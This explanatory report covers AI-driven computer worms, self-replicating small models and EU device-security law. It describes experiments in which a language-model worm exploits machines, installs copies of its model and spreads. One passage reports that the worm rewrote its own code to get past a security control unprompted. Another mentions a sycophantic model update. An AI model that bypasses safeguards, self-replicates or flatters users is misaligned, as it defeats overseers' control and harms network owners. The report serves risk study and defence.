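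A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, exploited a single flaw in Windows, so computers patched against that flaw were safe from it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed attacks with an open-weight language model, which examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. They did not retrain the model, and they do not name it, but it dates from 2025 and fits on one data-centre chip (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

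Models of this size are bad at hacking by themselves. They forget passwords they have found, repeat attacks that have already failed and write faulty code. The team therefore added software that divided the work into stages, kept notes, looked up technical information and made the model drop approaches that weren't working. Ready-made tools did most of the copying. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b, underrated small models by testing them without this kind of help.

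The 33 machines were virtual and imitated a company's servers and workstations, along with devices such as a camera, a printer and a smart-home gateway. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine and left it alone for seven days. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4. The longest chains of infection had seven generations. The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities gives 73.8%.

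Only 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written it incorrectly. The worm made up for the failures by trying again from other infected machines. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some machines are harder to exploit than others, but the calculation shows why an unreliable model could still take over most of the network.

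The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a security control on a machine, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. The researchers had expected it might disable any safeguard within its reach, so they put its containment barriers outside the virtual machines.

### Why a patch or an account ban would not stop it

The planted flaws differed from machine to machine and included old software errors, default passwords, reused passwords and careless settings. A patch for one flaw would have protected only the few machines that had it, and the worm could still have entered the rest. To keep the worm off a particular machine, its owner would have to close every hole the model could use, including careless settings, for which there is no patch.

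The worm could also use flaws that were unknown when its model was trained. Three of the machines had flaws made public in April and May 2026. The software around the model supplied published information about them, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, one document with public instructions was enough. The model could turn a public warning into an attack without a person writing one, though it did not discover any new flaws. Owners who take weeks to install a fix would be exposed throughout that time.

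The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request or close an attacker's account. The Toronto worm had no such account because it was designed to run its model on machines it had broken into. When it takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs another copy of the model there. Infected cameras and printers, which can't run the model, send their prompts to a machine that can. If defenders disconnect one of the machines running the model, the remaining copies of the worm can switch to another. An attacker can also remove the model's refusals, as with gpt-oss-120b.

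The main experiments did not fully test this arrangement. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so the worm's copies shared a pool of GPUs outside the test network. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to machines with real GPUs, and it set up its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts. They therefore showed that the worm could break into machines and install its model, but in different experiments.

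A worm of this design would have difficulty running entirely on home devices, because hardly any household owns a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. An infected toy would depend on an infected machine in a company or data centre, and defenders could cut the connection between them.

### Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examine whether a worm could run on cheap devices without such a machine. The worm they describe would carry its model's weights or download them again from a public website. It would have no central server to shut down and could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, but it would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

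Their evidence comes from three main experiments, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises. In the first row, "inference" means running a model to get answers from it.

| Experiment | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware | A model with 9 billion weights got inference working on 8 of 9 hardware types | Spreading to other devices |
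| Splitting one model across many devices | A model with 26 billion weights ran on 15 Android TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second | Any attack on another device |
| Copying across a network | GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, reached all 8 emulated Android devices in 4 of 5 trials | Getting past a login; running the directing model on the devices |

The third experiment comes closest to a worm, but the researchers made it easy in two ways. First, each emulated device had an open port that required no login, so the model did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Second, the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it ran on a separate server and sent commands from there. A real worm built that way would have a central point that defenders could disconnect. The researchers say a self-copying model would not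 have this weakness.

Nobody combined the experiments. The small models that could run on cheap hardware could not complete the whole copying process, and GLM-5.2, which could complete it, could not run on the devices. According to Zhou and Freeman, models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them.

The open port is somewhat realistic, because Kimwolf got into many TV boxes through a similar opening. But its operators could reach those boxes only through proxy software already running in the home.

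The split model's slowness is a bigger obstacle. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 400-token answer takes 17 minutes. The Toronto worm sent its model hundreds of requests for each target. If infecting one new box required 300 answers of that length, it would take about three and a half days. Infecting 15 boxes, enough for a second copy of the model, would take over seven weeks. The number and length of answers are only illustrative, and a worm could spread much faster by repeating on identical boxes the steps that had worked on the first. It would then behave like a conventional worm on those boxes and need the model only for unfamiliar devices.

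A model split across 15 boxes also stops if one of them goes offline and no other box holds the same part. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online at once only 46% of the time. A worm would have to keep spare copies of every part.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate and add that small self-copying models may be possible soon after. In early December, less than four weeks of the forecast period remained. A small model that passes the test will have shown that it can copy itself between unsecured devices. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones, though its researchers stated the main limits of their tests.

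### Growth against cleaning

A slow worm gives people time to remove it. As an illustration, suppose one device is infected, the number of infected devices doubles every 4 days, and there is no shortage of vulnerable ones. After 60 days, the number will have doubled 15 times, to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

Doubling every 4 days corresponds to a continuous growth rate g of ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 a day. Now suppose people also clean infected devices, at a rate of c a day. If a device stays infected for 5 days on average, c is 1/5, or 0.2. Starting from I₀ infected devices, the number after t days is

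I(t) = I₀ · e^((g − c)t)

The infection grows if g is larger than c and shrinks if c is larger.

| Average time until someone cleans a device | Net growth rate per day | Infected after 60 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.173 | 32,768 |
| 100 days | 0.163 | About 18,000 |
| 10 days | 0.073 | About 81 |
| 5 days | −0.027 | Fewer than one, on average |

The break-even cleaning time is 5.8 days. Slower cleaning would not end the outbreak but can still make it far smaller, as the 10-day row shows. With 5-day cleaning, an outbreak that had reached 10,000 devices would fall to about 2,000 after 60 days.

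Consumer devices rarely get such prompt attention. iPhone owners installed iOS 26 at roughly the speed in the 100-day row, which would hardly slow the worm. Owners of TV boxes may never find out that theirs is infected. Somebody who can act on many devices at once, such as an internet provider that blocks the worm's traffic, is much more likely to reach five days than millions of households acting separately.

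Mirai spread far faster than this. It appeared in August 2016 and tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras, routers and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) measured an early doubling time of 75 minutes, 77 times faster than doubling every 4 days, and about 65,000 infected devices within 20 hours. At that early rate, people would have had to clean each device within about 1.8 hours of infection, on average, to stop Mirai from growing. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which existed only in working memory, but another infected device could soon reinfect it if the password was unchanged.

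Mirai relied on central machines to spread. An infected device reported each working password it found to a server, and the operators' machines then installed the malware on the new victim. Defenders could target those machines, as they later did with the servers behind the TV-box botnets. A worm that carried its own model could spread without such machines, so defenders would have to work on the infected devices and the connections between them.

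### How near the threat is

Critics of Anthropic's report object mainly to the test conditions. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, wrote that no model in the experiments had copied itself, hacked anything or acted on its own initiative, and that Anthropic had designed the tests to succeed. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the simplified tests removed some security steps.

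Kurtzer is right about the hacking, since there was no security to bypass. He also has a point about self-replication, because the model giving the orders stayed where it was. But the experiment was meant to test whether a model could carry out the whole copying procedure, and GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test that could. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the report as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

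The Toronto experiment did include break-ins, but the researchers had planted at least one flaw on every machine. The machines had no antivirus software or active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to test how the worm handled realistic flaws, many of which criminals already use, not whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones. That answers the charge that the test was rigged, but it also means nobody knows how far the worm would get in an ordinary company, where it might spend days trying to enter secure machines and set off an alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the study stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate undetected.

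Some experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect the size of the models to expose such a worm, because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thinks it is infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to copy itself, and worries more about criminals who use AI to speed up what they already do.

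This objection is strong for the largest models but weak for small ones. A model with 9 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film. A TV box can download that much without attracting attention, though a thermostat might not. In the Toronto design, devices without a GPU never receive the weights.

Weak hardware used to be the main reason not to worry about this kind of malware. In October 2025 the newsletter Import AI (2025) described a prototype that used a model on the victim's own computer. The prototype's maker said the technique was limited to high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with AI chips. Anthropic's TV boxes show that a much wider range of hardware can run a model, though slowly. The Toronto worm avoids this problem by using someone else's powerful machine, but it has to find one first.

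The remaining objection is that criminals don't need AI worms. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Kimwolf infected about two million devices without a model to plan its attacks, and did so far faster than 15 TV boxes could. Someone who wants a large botnet of common, badly secured boxes gains little from an AI worm.

The worm would matter more for uncommon products. Criminals have had little reason to write an attack for a talking toy that sold 5,000 units, so the toy may have escaped attack despite poor security. Guan and colleagues argue that attacks tailored to each machine become worthwhile everywhere once the victims' own hardware supplies the computing power, because even a machine without valuable data can serve as a base for the next attack. Their argument leaves out the effort of building the worm, but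 that effort would be spread over every device it infects.

The experiments suggest that a worm with its own model is feasible on badly protected networks that contain powerful machines. The evidence is weaker for a worm that runs only on cheap household devices, because the small models have not yet completed even the simplified test and the larger one ran elsewhere.

### GovAI's estimate of the damage

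A worm becomes a disaster when it gets into software that nearly everyone uses. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the danger from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They think the main bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, an attack that needs no action by the user, lets the attacker run code remotely with high privileges, and works on widely used software.

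Their best evidence comes from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other people had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. GovAI estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Before the leak, the people behind these worms had evidently lacked only the exploits. Both worms could have done far more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti put the worst case for attacks of this kind at around $100 billion.

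Their risk model combines how many attackers could make such a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much damage it would do. AI increases the number who could make one. In the scenario they study, access to a leading open-weight model without safeguards enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. The expected damage from the first major worm then rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

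They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, about the scenario. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and their answers are not independent of the report because they had read an early version of it. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable middling hackers are. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

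The respondents also considered two ways of reducing the risk: keeping the model on its developer's servers with safeguards, and giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. The median respondent expected both to help. Several doubted four months would be long enough, and some thought publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

The median expert predicted that AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029, but the survey closed before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, which was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative and can't rule out that an open model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet their definition. Anthropic published its assessment of a Mythos preview in April 2026. If open models stay 3 to 12 months behind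 the best closed ones, as the Singapore Consensus estimates, one comparable to Mythos should be available by about April 2027.

The bottleneck matters less for the products most at risk from a household worm. An attacker needs an elite exploit to get into a well-maintained computer, but Mirai needed only factory passwords, and UniPwn used a key that every robot shared. The Toronto worm also took over most of its network through published flaws and bad settings. If AI gets better at writing exploits, the danger would therefore increase most for phones and computers, whose makers have already removed the easy ways in.

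### What network operators could detect

Guan and colleagues built the Toronto worm without any features for hiding, and they list three signs that appeared consistently. Infected machines regularly connected to other machines on unusual ports, the worm added its own login keys to machines it had taken over, and it tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another. A company that records logins and network connections could look for all three. The researchers warn that a criminal could tell the model to delete records or imitate normal traffic.

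Some signs of infection would be harder to remove because the worm depends on the activity that produces them. An infected printer without a GPU has to send prompts to a machine that has one, hundreds of times for each new target, which normal printing does not require. A GPU server that processes these prompts will be busy when its owner has given it no work. On cheap devices, the processor would be under heavy load for days, and devices that shared one model would have to exchange data for every token.

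Operators also have time to notice an infection. The Toronto worm needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, though Guan and colleagues expect faster chips and more efficient models to shorten that time. Operators can use the delay to disconnect infected machines and cancel stolen passwords. They can also prepare by dividing their networks so that a camera can't contact the payroll server. At home, putting toys, cameras and TV boxes on a guest network gives some of the same protection if the router keeps the devices on it apart.

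An internet provider sees less because it can't look inside the home network, but it can spot a household that suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar addresses. It can then warn the customer or block the traffic. The infected device will still have the flaw that let the worm in, and in most cases only its maker can fix that.

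## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: who must patch, and for how long

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require companies that sell connected products there to fix security flaws free of charge, usually for at least five years. The duty covers most hardware and software, including vacuum cleaners, cameras and toys. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

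The reporting duty also applies to products that reached the market before December 2027. The other duties apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, so a robot bought for Christmas 2026 will probably never come under the five-year rule.

### What the Act covers

The Act applies to hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to another device or a network. Separate rules cover cars and medical devices. A product includes any remote processing it needs for one of its functions, provided the maker developed the processing software or is responsible for it. Under this definition, DJI's message broker is part of the vacuum, and Energize Lab's servers are part of the Eiliko robot.

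The Act usually does not cover a hosted model that people use only through a website. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the European Commission issued in July 2026, explains that the Act applies only if users receive software to run on their own systems. Gemini's phone app and the servers behind it could therefore fall under the Act, while the same assistant in a browser might not. The guidance is not binding, so courts may interpret the Act differently.

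A maker must assess its product's risks and then meet the requirements that apply. Several of these requirements correspond to failures in the earlier cases.

| Requirement | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Protection from unauthorised access | One login that reached every Romo |
| No more data than the product needs | Eiliko's searchable store of 13 million conversations |
| Secure settings when sold | TV boxes with debug access switched on |
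| Automatic security updates by default, with an opt-out | Routers that nobody updates |
| A contact address and a policy for people who report flaws | Hypershell's refusal to accept reports |

The Act is worded generally. For example, it requires "appropriate control mechanisms" against intruders but does not expressly forbid giving every robot the same key. Unitree could argue that a shared key was appropriate, though that would be hard to defend. The Act also bars makers from selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

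Makers can assess most products themselves. Stricter procedures apply to a list of "important" products, which includes security cameras, smart locks, home voice assistants and connected toys that talk or film. Orrick reports that makers of these toys can still do their own assessment if they follow an approved European standard for the toy's main function. Robot vacuums and humanoids are not on the list, so they face a less strict cybersecurity check than these toys do. Separate machinery rules may cover a humanoid's physical safety.

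### How long support lasts

The support period is the time during which the maker must handle vulnerabilities. It must match how long people are likely to use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. The Act lists routers and operating systems as products that often need longer support. Since routers can stay in service for up to ten years, a maker that ended support after five would have trouble justifying that decision.

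The maker chooses the support period, which gives it a reason to predict a short life for its own product. Authorities can ask for its reasoning and will publish average support periods for each type of product. The Commission can set a higher minimum where makers' choices look inadequate. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

The support period seems to run from when the maker first supplies the product. If a toy then spends a year in a warehouse, its buyer may get only four years of support.

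Makers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. Automatic updates should speed up patching and lower f, the share of copies that never get a fix. Owners can still turn the updates off, and a toy without Wi-Fi won't receive them.

### Who counts as the maker

A company that sells a toy under its own name is the manufacturer under the Act, even if another company designed and built the toy. It is responsible for vulnerabilities in the finished toy, including its components, even if a supplier failed to pass on a repair. When it finds a flaw in a component, it must also tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has developed. However, it may be unable to repair a model that it did not train.

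Importers must check that the maker has completed the assessment, prepared the documents and stated when support ends. They may not sell a product they have reason to think breaks the rules. But the specific checks concern paperwork, and a maker that plants malware can sign a false declaration. An online marketplace that only connects buyers with sellers has none of an importer's duties. If a family orders a TV box directly from a seller outside the EU, there may be no company in Europe for the authorities to pursue.

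People who give away open-source software without making money from it are largely exempt from the Act. A foundation or company that sustains such software for commercial use may count as a "steward", which must have a security policy and has some reporting duties but cannot be fined. How the Act applies to OpenClaw depends on who runs it and whether they earn money from it.

Open-weight models fit these categories poorly. The Act defines software as computer code and open-source software as software whose source code is public, but a model's weights are numbers. A court might treat a model file as software, as part of a larger program or as data. For a household, this classification matters less than who sold the product, because a company that builds gpt-oss-120b or a smaller model into a product has to secure that product either way.

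A manufacturer that fails to meet the security requirements or its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €600 million. For a toy company with a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fine is almost four years' sales, though authorities must consider the company's size when setting the fine. Importers can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, again whichever is higher.

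### Reporting an exploited flaw

The reporting duty begins when a maker learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
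| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

One example of a severe incident is an intruder slipping malicious code into the maker's update channel. Makers file both kinds of report on one website, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, and the national team normally passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. The maker must also tell affected users.

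A flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has found does not trigger the first kind of report. Azdoufal's access to the Romos and Laflamme's tests on two Unitree robots would probably not have counted as active exploitation, because neither of them was a malicious actor. The authorities will therefore hear about attacks like Kimwolf but may not hear about a serious flaw that a maker has known of for months. This limits paperwork and avoids discouraging companies from working with researchers, but the number of reports will understate the number of dangerous products.

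Companies may have to report the same event under several EU laws, including the data protection rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal for a single entry point for these reports. The Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating the proposal in June.

### A talking bear from sale to year six

Suppose a company starts selling a talking bear in March 2028. A small model inside the bear recognises its name and answers simple requests, and a hosted model handles longer conversations. The company expects families to use the bear for five years.

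Before selling the bear, the maker must write a risk assessment covering the toy and the remote software the maker is responsible for, list the main software components, and complete the procedure for connected toys. The bear needs automatic updates that are on by default and a way for parents to erase its data. The packaging or the shop's website might list March 2033 as the end of support.

If the company runs the hosted model itself, the servers are part of the product. If it rents access to a model that another company designed and controls, that service is probably outside the Act. The bear's own software is still covered, so the risk assessment should consider what happens if the rented model returns something dangerous.

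Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday in 2030 that criminals are listening through its toy bears. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If a fix is ready ten days after the discovery, the final report is due within 14 days after that. Meanwhile, the company must tell parents what they can do, such as disconnecting the bear from Wi-Fi. If it knew how to repair the flaw but waited three months, it would break the duty to act without delay, though the authorities would have to argue about what delay was reasonable.

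In April 2033, the bear enters its sixth year and the company no longer has to fix new flaws. For those flaws f is 1, unless the company keeps fixing them voluntarily. If the bear can deliver a notice, the company should have used it to tell owners that support has ended. Security updates must stay available for at least ten years after their release, so one from January 2033 must stay online until January 2043. A family that finds the bear in an attic can still install the old updates, but these protect only against flaws the company fixed before it stopped support.

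Unlike the duty to patch, the duty to report has no end date. If criminals start exploiting a new flaw in the sixth year and the company learns of it, the company apparently must still warn the authorities within 24 hours, even though it no longer has to fix the flaw.

### When bad behaviour counts as a vulnerability

The bear might also start telling children to keep secrets from their parents. Whether this is a vulnerability depends mainly on why it happens, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat".

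If an outsider edits the bear's stored memory, as Azdoufal did with an Eiliko, the missing access check is clearly a vulnerability. Prompt injection probably qualifies too, because an attacker exploits the model's susceptibility to hostile text. The Act's passage on high-risk AI supports that reading. Under that passage, makers should consider attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's "use, behaviour or performance", including by poisoning its training data or giving it misleading inputs.

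It is less clear whether the Act covers a faulty update when no attacker is involved, as when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. A lawyer could argue that EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harmful events as well as deliberate attacks. But the Act is about cybersecurity and leaves other safety risks to other laws, such as those on general product safety. On the more natural reading, those other laws would apply to a toy bear that gives bad advice, and the company would not have to file the 24-hour report.

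An owner who bypasses the bear's safeguards by talking to it is another doubtful case. The weakness exists, but the Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor uses it without the system owner's permission, so a teenager experimenting on their own bear does not qualify. If a stranger could use the same wording in a message the bear reads aloud, the maker would have a security problem.

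The Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read strictly, this could bar any assistant that reads strangers' messages, because developers know that prompt injection has no complete cure. Under a more workable reading, compliance would depend on whether an attacker could use the weakness effectively in practice and what the maker has done about it. According to Orrick, under the Commission's guidance, makers are expected to change a product's design or purpose if they cannot otherwise reduce its risks enough. The bear's maker could leave out web browsing and messages from strangers, but an email assistant has to read strangers' messages.

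Repairing a model also makes it harder to follow the rule that security updates should, where technically feasible, come separately from new features. A programmer can often correct a missing access check without changing anything else. Retraining a model to resist one attack may change its answers to unrelated questions, so parents who want only the repair may get a bear that behaves differently. The company also has to judge whether the new model is a substantial modification, for example because it changes the bear's purpose or its security risks. If it is, the affected parts must be assessed again. The company would then have to reconsider the support period, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the period does not restart automatically.

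The EU's AI Act sets separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. A product that falls under both laws can meet the AI Act's requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and documenting that it does. A talking toy is not high-risk just because it contains a language model. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists a new provision on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act that has applied since 2 August.

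### Britain, California and the American label

Britain's rules took effect on 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. They ban default passwords that are shared or easy to guess, require a public contact for reporting flaws, and make companies state the minimum time they will provide security updates. They are more explicit about passwords than the EU's law but don't set a minimum update period, so a maker can choose a short one as long as it discloses it.

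California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets that standard if each unit has a unique password or makes the user set a new one before first use. The law would have stopped much of Mirai's spread, but it does not require makers to supply updates.

| | Shared default passwords | Security updates | Support period |
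|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | No express ban, but secure settings and access control | Required and free | Usually at least five years, with the end date stated |
| Britain | Banned | Not required | Any length, but the maker must state it |
| California | Must be unique or changed at first use, for devices reachable from outside | Not required | No rule |

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the Act for consumer devices. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, with a code that shoppers could scan to learn about a product's security and support. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the scheme's administration, withdrew in December 2025. Even if the scheme succeeded, it would not cover products whose makers chose not to apply.

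Without a disclosure rule like the EU's, American shoppers have had little information about how long products will be supported. In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a survey of 184 connected products, from hearing aids to door locks. The product web pages for 163 of them (89%) did not state how long the maker would provide software updates, so buyers could rarely have compared products by length of support. The staff warned that leaving this out could break existing consumer law in some cases. The survey measured only what makers disclosed, not how long they actually supported the products.

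### Moxie and the Humane AI Pin

A support date gives users little protection if the maker disappears before then. Two American companies abandoned AI products within a few months of each other. The two cases are a useful test of the EU's five-year rule, although it would not have covered either product.

Moxie was a robot that cost about $800 and talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that a funding round had collapsed and the company was closing. Moxie relied on a hosted language model, so it could not hold its usual conversations without Embodied's servers.

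Embodied then helped create OpenMoxie, a free program that owners can run on a home computer in place of the company's servers. It also sent out a firmware update that let Moxie connect to the program. Owners still needed some technical confidence and an account with a provider of hosted models. A robot that stayed switched off until Embodied's servers closed would have missed the update.

Volunteers can repair OpenMoxie because its code is public. Embodied did not open the robot's own firmware in the same way, so a flaw there would be much harder for volunteers to fix. Parents who run OpenMoxie also take over part of Embodied's job, since they have to keep the replacement server secure.

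Humane's AI Pin was a $699 voice-controlled device worn on clothing. On 18 February 2025 HP announced that it was buying much of Humane's technology for $116 million, and owners learned that the Pin's servers would close ten days later. After that, calls, messages and AI answers stopped working, and the Pin could do little more than tasks such as checking its battery. Humane offered refunds only to recent buyers. Hobbyists later got their own software running on the Pin, including a project called PenumbraOS. HP was best placed to patch the original system, but it had little reason to do so because it had acquired Humane's software and not a business selling Pins.

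The EU's law would have changed less in these cases than its five-year minimum for support suggests. A maker that is closing and can no longer comply must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops. An importer or shop that learns of the closure must also pass on the news. None of them has to refund buyers, take over the patching or publish the code. A fine would also have little effect on a company with no money.

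A solvent company could also switch off its servers during the support period, because the duty to handle vulnerabilities does not require it to keep a service running. Consumer law might give the buyer a claim for the lost functions. Switching off the servers may even be the easiest way to secure the device, since a Pin that cannot connect to anything gives a remote attacker little to exploit.

Abandoned products that still work pose the greater danger to other people. A camera or router may keep working for years after its last update, so its owner has no reason to replace it. A companion robot that stops working when its server shuts down mainly harms the people who paid for it or had grown attached to it. Owners who revive one have to keep it both running and secure.

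### Locked devices and the right to change them

An abandoned product is much harder to revive if it accepts only software its maker has signed. The same restriction keeps malware out of the firmware, so the question is who should be able to lift it.

Makers can argue that modified products endanger people other than the owner. Someone could buy a talking bear, install software that records children, and sell it to another family. Altered firmware could disable a humanoid robot's collision detection, and the robot could then injure a visitor. Ordinary owners may also struggle to tell a helpful modification from a malicious one, as did the people who pasted ClawHavoc's commands into their computers. And a maker that must keep its products secure for five years will reasonably worry about supporting copies whose software it has never seen.

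Owners reply that the maker is sometimes the problem, as with the TV boxes that Google accuses Videostrong of infecting. An owner may also want to stop a Unitree robot from reporting to outside servers, or replace a vacuum's cloud service with one at home. Researchers had to get past some makers' protections to find the flaws described in earlier sections. Once a maker has gone, nobody else can install a repair on a locked device, so every remaining flaw in its firmware stays there.

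The Act does not settle this dispute, but some of its wording favours owners. It requires products to protect their software and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", so the test is the user's permission rather than the maker's. But it does not oblige makers to provide a way to install other software. People can modify a bear for their own home without becoming its manufacturer, but anyone who substantially modifies bears and sells them becomes the manufacturer of at least the affected parts and must support them. Ordinary repairs need not count as substantial modifications, but a small business that wanted to rebuild abandoned Moxies with new software might find the duties too expensive.

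In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is another obstacle because it generally forbids breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted software. Temporary exemptions, which the government reviews every three years, allow owners to break these locks for some repairs, but do not allow people to distribute the tools for doing so. An owner may therefore be allowed to break a lock but not know how to make the tool needed.

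One compromise is to let owners unlock a device deliberately. Many Google Pixel phones allow this. Unlocking erases the phone, so a thief does not get the data, and the phone then shows a warning whenever it starts. A toy could require someone to hold down a button inside the battery compartment, which remote malware cannot do, and could speak its warning aloud. A fraudster could still talk an owner into pressing the button. A dishonest seller might also remove the warning, so the part that produces it would have to stay locked.

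Robot makers could open some parts and lock others. An owner might replace the speech software and the cloud connection while a separate, locked controller limited the motors' speed and force. The robot would cost more to design, and an altered speech system could still frighten a child, but a faulty modification would be less likely to injure anyone.

The Act encourages makers to consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that promises to keep patching the product. Source code alone is not enough if the device still rejects software that the maker hasn't signed. Publishing the signing key would let owners install their own software, but it would let attackers do the same. A safer final update would let each owner add their own key, but only with the device in hand, so that a key added to one device would not work on others.

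A company that runs out of money may not be able to issue a last update. It could prepare one in advance and deposit it, with the source code, at an independent organisation that would release both if the company failed. The organisation would need to guard the deposit, since an early leak would help attackers study every copy still in use. It would also need servers to deliver the update, which customers could pay for through a small charge in the purchase price.
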